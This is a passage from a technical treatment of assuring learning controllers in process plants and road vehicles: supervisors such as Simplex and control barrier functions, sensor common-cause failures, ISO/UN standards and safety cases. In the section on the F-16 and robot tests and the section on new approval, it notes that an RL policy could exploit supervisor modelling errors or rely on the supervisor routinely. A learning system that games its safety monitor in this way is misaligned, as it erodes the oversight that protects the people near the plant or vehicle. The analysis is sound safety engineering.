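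The shutdown system's own log is a poor place to look for this drift, because the alarm and the operator deal with nine demands in ten. Even after the controller has drifted to one demand a year, the shutdown function will trip only about once in ten years. If trips occur at random, a reviewer who comes every five years and reads only that log has a 61% chance of finding no trips since the last review.

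The alarm log is much more informative. At one demand a year, the chance of five years without a high-pressure alarm is below 1%. A single alarm in a year is weak evidence of a higher rate, because the chance of at least one is about 10% even at the original rate. Two or more in the same year would have about a 1-in-200 chance at that rate, and should prompt the owner to redo the analysis.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. The owner could count how often the pressure exceeds a threshold somewhat below the alarm limit, and compare that with the count from the first months after start-up. A rise from twice a month to every few days will show within weeks. Even if the count falls, a controller that learns from calm running can still get worse at handling surges.

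Operators can also hide demands without meaning to. If they distrust the controller and take over whenever the pressure starts to climb, neither the alarm nor the shutdown system records a demand, so a reviewer should look at how often operators switch to manual control. The reviewer should also check the overall alarm rate, because operators who get many alarms a shift may respond more slowly to the one that matters, and the assumed failure rate of one in ten will then be too low.

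### AI inside the safety instrumented system

The other option is to put the learned component into the shutdown function. In a 2024 presentation on AI and safety instrumented systems, Myklebust and colleagues expected this only "in rare cases", where the owner wants more autonomy. There is little reason to do it on the vessel, since comparing one pressure reading with a fixed limit is enough. A learned component would make more sense where no single measurement reveals the danger in time.

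Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, but the wording of its row on fault correction doesn't support so strict a reading. Her practical objections are stronger. The restrictions on safety software are meant to keep it simple enough for people to verify completely, and a trained model is too complex for that. A safety function must also behave as specified every time, because an unexpected action can confuse people and make a dangerous situation worse. She accepts, however, that training could improve safety by covering more situations than the designers first thought of.

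Myklebust and colleagues describe the work that would have to be added to the IEC 61511 lifecycle for AI. The project team first decides what the AI will do and how much autonomy it will have, then analyses the risks the AI introduces and writes requirements for it. Next, the team prepares the data, then trains and tests the AI. Once the system is running, someone has to monitor its inputs and outputs and decide when to retrain it. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases, though some IEC 61508 methods may help.

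Their design starts from an arrangement in ISO/IEC TR 5469 that surrounds the model with limits and a backup, and changes it in two ways. First, they separate the component that monitors the model from the supervisor that acts on the findings, and they want the supervisor to be a person so that people will trust the system. Second, they add a component that retrains the model offline and tests it again before it replaces the one in service. A person could reasonably approve such a replacement, but could not check each decision of a function that has to close a valve within seconds.

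They see more immediate uses for AI elsewhere in the lifecycle, such as finding conflicting assumptions in hazard studies or sorting records of failures and demands. Sorting records could help a reviewer notice a drifting controller. But if the tool labelled real demands as false trips, the reviewer could miss the drift, so someone would need to check a sample of its labels by hand.

The presentation left open how responsibility for AI should be divided between IEC 61508, which manufacturers mostly use, and IEC 61511, which plant owners use. A manufacturer could train and test a model once for many customers, but would know little about conditions in each plant. The owner has the plant's data, but few plants have staff who could judge whether a neural network has learned the right thing from that data.

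## Designing a supervisor that limits a learning controller

Engineers who want a controller to keep learning in service can try to make the plant safe whatever the controller does. They put a supervisor between the controller and the equipment. The supervisor is a separate function, usually not learned, that limits or overrides the controller at run time. Assessors can then concentrate on the supervisor, which is simple and doesn't change. On a process plant, this is the main way to argue for usage level D, the only level at which ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows online learning.

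Aviation engineers call the approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a supervisor two aims: to keep the system within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, to pass on the controller's commands unchanged.

A simple storage tank can show how the designs differ. It has a floor area of 2 square metres, and the liquid must not rise above 3.0 m. With the inlet valve fully open, 0.02 cubic metres flow in every second, which raises the level by 1 cm a second. The valve closes at a steady speed over 60 seconds, and nothing flows out. During closure the inflow averages 0.01 cubic metres a second, so another 0.6 cubic metres enter and the level rises by 0.3 m. The supervisor must therefore start closing a fully open valve by the time the level reaches 2.7 m. If the valve is still fully open at 2.8 m, no command can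 keep the level from passing 3.0 m.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs the learning controller with a simple backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers safely and to update controllers while a system was running. On the tank, the backup closes the valve at full speed, and the supervisor repeats these steps every second:

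1. The learner proposes a valve movement.
2. The supervisor uses a model of the tank to calculate the level and valve position one second ahead.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the level within 3.0 m from there.
4. If so, it passes on the learner's command. If not, the backup starts closing the valve.

The supervisor accepts a command only if the backup could still save the tank afterward. If the backup can save the tank at the start, it can do so after every later step, no matter how the learner behaves.

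The designers also have to decide when the learner gets control back. If it does so as soon as the immediate danger has passed, control may switch back and forth rapidly and wear out the valve. A separate release condition, such as waiting until someone has drained the tank to 2.5 m, avoids this.

American F-16 fighters carry a supervisor of this type to protect human pilots. It continuously predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

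### Clipping the output

Clipping is simpler. The designers choose a permitted range for the command, and the supervisor replaces any value outside it with the nearest permitted one. If the range for the valve is 0 to 50% open and the learner outputs 80%, the valve opens to 50%. The supervisor needs no model of the plant, and an assessor can check the code easily.

However, clipping cannot stop the tank from overflowing. Even a limit of 10% lets in 0.002 cubic metres a second, which raises the level from 2.0 m to 3.0 m in about 17 minutes. The general reason, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, is that the danger depends on the state of the system, which does not respond instantly to a command. Clipping is more useful where the command almost directly sets the dangerous quantity, such as the speed of a motor.

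### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, expresses the remaining safety margin as a number. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, let L be the level in metres and v the valve opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A valve that starts at v takes 60v seconds to close, during which the level rises by 0.3v² metres. The margin is therefore

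h = 3.0 − L − 0.3v²

With the valve fully open, the margin runs out at 2.7 m. With the valve half open, it runs out at 2.925 m.

The supervisor allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here α is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. For a plant with state x and command u, whose motion is f(x) + g(x)u, the condition becomes

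∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

In this general form, α can be any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The supervisor picks the one closest to the learner's:

minimise ‖u − u_learner‖², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the actuators

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this combination with cars in mind. For many systems the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that a computer can solve at every control step.

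On the tank, u is the speed of the valve, from −1/60 of its travel per second (closing) to +1/60 (opening). The barrier condition is then

−0.01v − 0.6vu + αh ≥ 0

Suppose the valve is fully open, the level is 2.6 m and α is 0.05 per second. The margin is 0.1 m, and u can be at most −1/120, so the valve must close at half speed or faster. If the learner commands the valve to stay open, the supervisor closes it at exactly half speed. If the learner is closing it at full speed, the supervisor changes nothing.

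With this α, the supervisor first restricts a fully open valve at 2.5 m. Doubling α moves that point to 2.6 m but makes the intervention more abrupt. A Simplex supervisor intervenes only at about 2.7 m and then closes the valve at full speed.

Without the term 0.3v², h would be 3.0 − L, and a tank at 2.9 m with its valve fully open would appear to have a 10 cm margin when it was already certain to overflow. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that the optimisation may have no solution when safety and actuator limits conflict. For linear systems, they provide tests that designers can use to rule this out over a given region. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the optimisation finds no solution.

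### What the guarantee assumes

The Simplex and barrier designs guarantee that the level never exceeds 3.0 m, but only on four premises. The measurements must be correct, the model must match the plant, the system must be able to reach a safe state, and the engineers must have expressed every hazard as a limit. Small errors are enough to break the guarantee on the tank:

| What is wrong | Highest level if a fully open valve starts closing at a reading of 2.7 m |
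|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 m |
| The sensor reads 10 cm too low | 3.10 m |
| The inflow is 0.025 cubic metres a second | 3.08 m |
| The valve takes 90 seconds to close | 3.15 m |
| The valve sticks at 10% open | No maximum, as the level keeps rising by 6 cm a minute |

To allow for the sensor error, the higher inflow and the slower valve together, the supervisor would have to start closing the valve earlier, at about 2.34 m. No margin helps if the valve sticks open, because the supervisor then cannot bring the tank to a safe state. The tank needs a second valve or an overflow pipe to cover that failure.

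The fourth premise is the hardest to check. A level limit does nothing to stop the learner from filling the tank with the wrong liquid, and closing the inlet might overfill another tank upstream. The engineers behind the F-16 system had to write many requirements that no altitude limit could express, such as not starting a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to turn the system off, and plant operators might well do the same with a supervisor that keeps interrupting production. (Supervisors for AI models that write text have a harder version of this problem, since nobody can reduce harmful text to a numerical limit.)

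The standards organisation ASTM has standardised run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard distinguishes the limit that the system must never exceed from the trigger threshold at which the supervisor acts. For the tank, these are 3.0 m and 2.7 m. It divides the supervisor into a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an "input manager", which checks incoming data before the other parts use them.

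One of these checks compares independent measurements with a known model of how the system behaves. The tank's level should rise by 1 cm a second when the valve is fully open. If the reading instead stays flat for ten seconds, the sensor is probably stuck. The check would miss a sensor that always reads 10 cm too low, because its reading would still rise at the right speed.

Designers also have to show that the supervisor works everywhere the learner will operate. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in their account of it, *ASTM F3269*, that every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designers have to add it or forbid operation there.

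### When both share a sensor

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards, or that causes a dangerous event and disables the safeguard against it. A sensor shared by the learner and the supervisor is an obvious source. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner's own mistakes would overfill the tank once in ten years without a supervisor, and that the supervisor's program or valve fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one overflow in 10,000 years.

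Now suppose the shared level sensor sticks at a low reading once in 100 years. As on the pressure vessel, this misleads both the controller and the supervisor, and the tank overflows. The total rises to 0.0101 overflows a year, or one every 99 years. The sensor causes 99% of them, so a supervisor ten times as reliable would make almost no difference.

If the supervisor has its own sensor of the same quality, and technicians test it every year, that sensor will be stuck about 0.5% of the time. The learner's sensor can still stick, which raises demands slightly to 0.11 a year. The supervisor now fails on 0.6% of those demands, so the tank overflows about once in 1,500 years.

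This assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Two identical sensors in the same tank may collect the same deposits, or the same technician may miscalibrate both. If 10% of sticking failures affect both sensors, the tank overflows about once in 600 years, and these joint failures make up more than 60% of the risk. Engineers call the 10% share the beta factor, and a reviewer should ask what evidence supports the chosen value.

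Sensors that work on different principles, such as a float and a pressure gauge, are less likely to fail together. The same reasoning applies to software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated faults and design faults that are common in learned components, and it favors different algorithms or types of sensor. A second neural network trained on the same data would be a poor supervisor for the first.

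### Tests on a fighter jet and a mobile robot

The most demanding recent test used a human pilot in place of a learning controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier-function supervisor installed on a modified F-16 and tested in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. In most scenarios, the pilot tried to break the limits.

Instead of solving an optimisation, their supervisor mixes two commands:

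command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The supervisor simulates starting the turn immediately and uses the smallest margin along that path to set λ. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and reaches 1 at the boundary, where the backup takes over.

In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In others, the aircraft stayed out of forbidden airspace even when the pilot repeatedly turned towards it. To limit g-force, the team clipped the commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. The paper counts all 14 scenarios as successes despite these overshoots. Singletary also heads a company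 that develops such supervisors.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) tested a Simplex design for mobile robots that follow a path. The supervisor kept the robot safe both in tests with injected faults and in separate tests with a controller that had learned by imitating examples.

Neither test involved a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL). This matters less than usual because the guarantee doesn't depend on the source of the commands, and a hostile pilot is a severe test. But an RL algorithm may try commands for months, far longer than the minutes a pilot spends attacking the limits. If the supervisor's model overestimates safety in some unusual state that allows higher throughput, training could lead the policy there. The g-force overshoots are a mild example of the type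 of modelling error that the policy could exploit.

### The cost of tight limits

A supervisor strict enough to be safe may leave the learner nothing useful to do. The Bureau of Indian Standards text acknowledges this problem for simple output limits, which can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter.

A badly designed supervisor on the tank has a similar effect. Suppose it starts closing the valve at 2.7 m, however far open the valve is. A learner that arrives with the valve fully open fills the tank to its 3.0 m capacity. A more careful learner that has already closed the valve halfway reaches only 2.775 m. The barrier function would let the careful learner continue to 2.925 m before closing the valve, so it too would finish at 3.0 m. However, the supervisor would then rely on a measurement of the valve's position, which can also be wrong.

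A supervisor needs a larger margin when engineers are uncertain about the plant. The supervisor that allowed for three errors had to act at 2.34 m, so the tank would stop filling at 2.64 m even when none of those errors occurred. Jäger and colleagues describe the same problem in Simplex designs, where the learner can operate only in the region from which engineers have proved that the backup can recover. Their remedy is to enlarge this region by preparing several backup controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. On the F-16, the supervisor began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

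*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a supervisor with a single setting that lets industrial users adjust how aggressively it intervenes. The paper also describes a faster approximation trained to imitate the supervisor, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

The objection is strongest when the learner's benefit comes from running close to the limit. If the benefit comes from filling the tank when electricity is cheap, even a generous margin may reduce it only slightly. Where the limit matters, better equipment may help more than better learning. For example, a valve that closes in 20 seconds would need only 0.1 m of margin on the tank instead of 0.3 m.

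### Whether a supervised learner needs new approval

Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, because the guarantee assumes nothing about that controller. If this is right, the controller can keep learning indefinitely under one approval. ASTM is more cautious. Its standard, still listed as active, lets developers upgrade the unassured function after certification to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval", so some modifications may still be needed. The standard also has no authority over process plants.

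The argument is sound for a perfect supervisor, but real supervisors fail, and the learner affects how often those failures matter. If the reward ignores interventions, an RL policy may learn to fill the tank at full speed and rely on the supervisor to stop the flow, so that an occasional safeguard becomes part of normal operation.

If the supervisor, including its sensor and valve, were as reliable as the pressure vessel's shutdown valve, it would have one dangerous failure in a million hours and, with yearly tests, fail on about 0.44% of demands. If the learner required it once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 230 years. If the learner later required it on every fill, the first fill after each failure would overflow the tank, so overflows would be as frequent as supervisor failures, about once in 114 years. Further demands could not make this much worse if someone repaired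 the supervisor after each failure.

An owner can keep the supervisor's reliability calculation independent of the learner by assuming constant demand from the start and grading the supervisor by its dangerous failures per hour. This still fails if the learner can make the supervisor less reliable, for example by moving the valve they share so often that it wears out early.

The supervisor must also be reliable enough for the whole safety argument to depend on it. Nagarajan and colleagues require the supervisor's parts to meet the same level of assurance that the learner's function would otherwise need. On a process plant, an owner who claims more than a tenfold risk reduction from the supervisor must build it to IEC 61511. Meeting these requirements is practical only while the supervisor stays simple. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that deciding when to intervene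 may require complex judgement under uncertainty, perhaps by another learned component. Approving the supervisor would then be at least as difficult as approving the learner.

Hobbs and colleagues add that a supervisor does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller, and that designers should not use a supervisor where a simple controller could do the job. Where a learner does need a supervisor, the owner can update the learner's parameters without a new assessment if the supervisor's premises still hold. A new sensor, a faster pump or a different liquid in the tank changes those premises, so the owner has to reassess the supervisor even if the learner has stayed the same.

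## Approving machine learning in road vehicles

Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians usually detect them with a neural network trained on camera images. It is hard to add simpler safeguards around this network, because any system that checked it would also have to locate the pedestrians. More of the approval work therefore concerns the network itself than it would in a process plant.

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to machine learning in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers harm from a function that works as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that use AI.

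### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (survival is uncertain). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid harm.

The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A get the rating QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the standard's table. If no grade is zero, it amounts to adding up the three numbers:

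| Severity + exposure + controllability | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

Suppose the detector fails in a town where people are often close to the road. A collision could kill someone (S3), and the situation is common (E4). If the car only assists an attentive driver, who would almost always brake anyway, controllability is C1 and the hazard gets ASIL B. A driverless taxi may use the same network, but nobody can make up for the failure, so controllability is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D.

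The opposite error, unintended braking, also needs a rating, because a car that brakes hard when nobody is in its path may be hit from behind. Abbaspour and colleagues rate some types of unintended braking at ASIL C.

### Why the software methods fit badly

For software, the ASIL determines which development methods ISO 26262 recommends, much as the SIL does in IEC 61508. One of these methods measures how many of a program's branches the tests have run. In conventional code, an untested branch may contain a fault. But a neural network carries out almost the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all the code. Branch coverage therefore does not measure whether the network recognises a person under an umbrella.

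The standard's methods also omit training, where most of the behaviour originates. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposed adding requirements for this stage. Engineers would have to analyse differences between training and service, such as a camera mounted at another angle or gradual changes in a city's appearance. They would also have to check how the loss function, the error score that training minimises, represents safety. If it counts a missed person on a distant pavement the same as one in the car's path, training may improve detection mainly of distant people, because the images contain more of them.

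### Harm without a malfunction

Low sun can dazzle a vehicle's camera so that the detector misses a person, even though no part has broken and the code has run as written. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 recognised that it did not cover such cases. Their work led to ISO 21448, which addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

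ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the function handles them safely. An adult crossing in daylight would be known and safe, and a person in front of a low sun might be known and unsafe. For the second scenario, engineers can improve the detector, add another type of sensor or exclude those conditions from the car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself.

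Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can list them. Engineers look for them in simulation and on the road, and each one they find becomes a known scenario they can work on. According to the white paper, the standard explicitly allows for situations with no training data and gives a method for reducing their number and effect. ISO 21448 also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, so the search continues after the car goes on sale (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

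A hazard rated low under ISO 26262 can still need further assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chip manufacturer Qualcomm, give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A network helps decide whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a parallel road for one, the car offers the feature where the driver still needs to steer. They grade this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and gives the low rating QM. But ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its first test, so any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. An assessor who sees QM next to a learned component should still ask for that assessment.

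### The AI safety lifecycle

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can issue before a full standard. Its introduction says that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document instead sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project. The developer therefore has to propose what counts as enough evidence, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept it.

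The specification also covers AI that isn't used for perception. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which falls under PAS 8800 but not under ISO 21448. A pedestrian detector needs ISO 26262, PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, but *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only the first two to a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

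Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a detector of stop signs through most of the lifecycle. He lectures at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work on the subject. The steps would be much the same for pedestrians:

1. An analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers turn this into requirements on the detector, such as finding the sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, and placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position.
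2. They translate these requirements into a measure that suits the network. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. It must reach at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign.
3. They write requirements for the data and check the data against them. The example has about 52,000 images from German roads, so the team removes signs that Britain does not use. It also finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
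4. After training, people outside the development team assemble a separate set of test images. It includes difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The team also adds artificial haze until the network falls below 0.90.
5. Each step supplies part of the assurance argument, and the team reports known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

Step 1 can hide repeated failures to detect the same person. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds and takes about 58 images at ten a second. If a pedestrian detector's misses are scattered, the other images easily make up for them. But the detector also meets the 95% requirement if it finds the same 19 out of 20 people in every image and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because that person wears dark clothes at night. Hawkins starts from the number of signs missed altogether,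 and an assessor should check that the final tests return to that measure.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of requirements that set inconsistent error limits. Their motorway check must be at least 99% correct and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It runs at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors where the second allows one. They offer the requirements only as a proof of concept, but a developer making a real submission would have to show which limit the design meets.

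PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Without such targets, a team can follow every step and still not know whether 0.90 is good enough. The problem is worse for newer designs in which one large network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because they may have no separate pedestrian detector to set a target for.

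ISO has begun turning the specification into a full standard. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Until both are finished, developers have to work with the 2024 text.

### No shutdown valve

Closing the inlet makes the pressure vessel safe, and a false trip interrupts production but rarely hurts anyone. A car has no equivalent action that is always safe. A car that brakes may be hit from behind, one that swerves may hit someone else, and one that has stopped in a tunnel or on a level crossing is still in danger.

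Late braking cannot always prevent a collision either. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 21 metres to stop. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 32 km/h when it reaches the child, whatever command the computer gives. The car would have had to slow down earlier, while the child was still standing between parked cars. A supervisor that made this decision would have to recognise the child and predict what the child might do, so it would probably need a learned component of its own.

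A laser scanner can provide some independent protection. It can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, and conventional software can then brake. ISO 26262 lets designers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that each meet ASIL B. But the scanner may also react to a plastic bag or spray from a lorry, and it provides little information for predicting that the child will step into the road. If designers use a second network instead, the assessor should ask for evidence that the two networks fail independently, as with the tank's level sensors.

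In a driver-assistance system, the driver is the independent layer of protection. Without a driver, the designers have to show directly that the learned part is good enough.

### How cars learn

Abbaspour and colleagues report that PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation. The specification's structure supports them, because clause 14.8.3 covers re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, in that order. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists "continuous learning and adaptation" from real-world data as part of the PAS 8800 lifecycle, which seems to conflict with this requirement if it is taken to mean that cars may learn as they drive. Hawkins adds that the process for managing datasets has to take account of weaknesses that appear after deployment.

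So the car may not change its own network while driving, even though the developer may learn from the road, because adjusting the network's parameters would create a modified system that nobody had approved. Cars can still make narrower adjustments. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the car check its camera every ten minutes and recalibrate it if necessary, which corrects the input without changing the network.

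The usual practice is offline learning on data from the whole fleet. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) fitted this loop into ISO 26262:

- Monitors in the cars flag images that the network got wrong, or that differ from its training data. In the second case, the car may also restrict the learned function.
- Engineers collect the images, and people label them.
- The developer trains a new version centrally and tests it, including on the vehicle's own computer.
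- The cars receive the new version, which stays fixed until the next one.

A fleet encounters rare events much sooner than a single car does. If one car would encounter a particular dangerous situation once in 50 years, a fleet of 5,000 encounters it about twice a week. A car learning alone would also lack the correct answers to learn from. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and no collision follows, its records don't show that anyone was there. But cars that share a software version also share its flaws, so a bad update affects all 5,000 at once.

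Vehicle regulators have taken the same view of new versions. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a session of the working party on automated vehicles at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which writes international vehicle rules. At that session, the manufacturers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software matters to the vehicle's type approval. The following spring, the International Telecommunication Union's expert praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for describing good practice, which is to develop the software, test it, freeze it and then deploy it. An earlier session had raised continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet, as a question for regulators, but UNECE gives no decision on it. If each car learned individually, 5,000 cars could soon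 be running 5,000 different networks, and a test of one would reveal little about the others.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for products that operate without a human driver. It requires the developer to write a safety case and lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and does not prescribe a technology. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case stopped being true. For the pedestrian detector, one indicator could be how often the laser scanner detects a person the camera network missed. Someone independent must assess the case, but the standard is voluntary, and a company can keep both the case and the assessment private.

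*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete, publicly available safety case for a research system, a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a simulated environment. The detector comes with a monitor for images unlike its training data, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes. The safety case is a useful model of how to connect claims to evidence, but the simulator tests the detector only on pedestrians that somebody has programmed.

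Companies have published less about commercial driverless vehicles. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites safety-case frameworks from Waymo and Aurora. A framework shows which claims a company intends to support. Outsiders can use it to look for missing hazards, but they need the test results to judge whether the claims are true.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. In findings published in January 2024, they reported that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision on the side of the car, and that it was programmed to pull over after such a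 collision. The designers had treated being out of the traffic lane as the safer state, but in this case moving there made the pedestrian's injuries worse.

The review covered that accident and how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the press, but not the whole argument for letting the taxis drive. Cruise, the company under investigation, paid for the review. An assessor of a safety case would have had to ask, before the accident, how the car would detect a person underneath it and what it would do then.

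### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for driverless cars. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries with type approval. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries without it, such as the United States and Canada, to adopt into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its own standards over the coming years.

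The requirements resemble UL 4600 more than a traditional vehicle test. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the technical regulation, requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and write a safety case. They must test the driving system virtually, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it in service and report on its safety. UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that the car must record data investigators can use.

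*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules do not reduce this comparison to a single number. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE). This suits a learned detector, because developers would soon train it for any fixed set of test pedestrians. It also means two authorities could examine the same evidence and disagree. Regulation No. 185 at least requires a manufacturer to convince an outside authority before selling the car. A country that relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles could adopt the technical regulation without adding that step.

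UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but governments normally have at least six months to object before a new UN Regulation takes effect. UNECE is already planning amendments to both versions. The drafting group expects to present intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, and the forum has also received comments on the use of AI in vehicles (UNECE).

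## Assembling the evidence: arguments, data and test hours

Many rows of the tables in IEC 61508 do not fit a learned component. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that developers have to fill the gap with other safety arguments. The assessor therefore expects a safety case that states what the developer claims, why the evidence supports the claim and what must stay true for the claim to hold.

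AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, shows how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developer uses a template to write the part of the argument that connects that stage's evidence to a claim. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The developer has to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

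### A safety case for the vessel's controller

In the pressure vessel example, engineers trained the RL controller's policy in a simulator and fixed it before start-up. The owner assumed one dangerous demand a year and built the shutdown function to SIL 3. The top claim of the safety case could then be that, on gas from the present wells, the controller causes no more than one dangerous demand a year.

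The mention of the present wells matters, because an AMLAS claim holds only in a defined environment. The claim also takes for granted that one demand a year is the right target. Hawkins and colleagues record this as an explicit assumption, which the owner has to support in the safety case for the whole plant. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Best objection so far |
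|---|---|---|---|
| One demand a year is a safe target | Hazard study and protection-layer calculation | The alarm works independently of the controller | Pressure may rise too fast for the operator to respond |
| Training covered the stated conditions | List of conditions, with simulator runs for each | The simulator reproduces the outlet valve's delay | Nobody has recorded a large surge on the real vessel |
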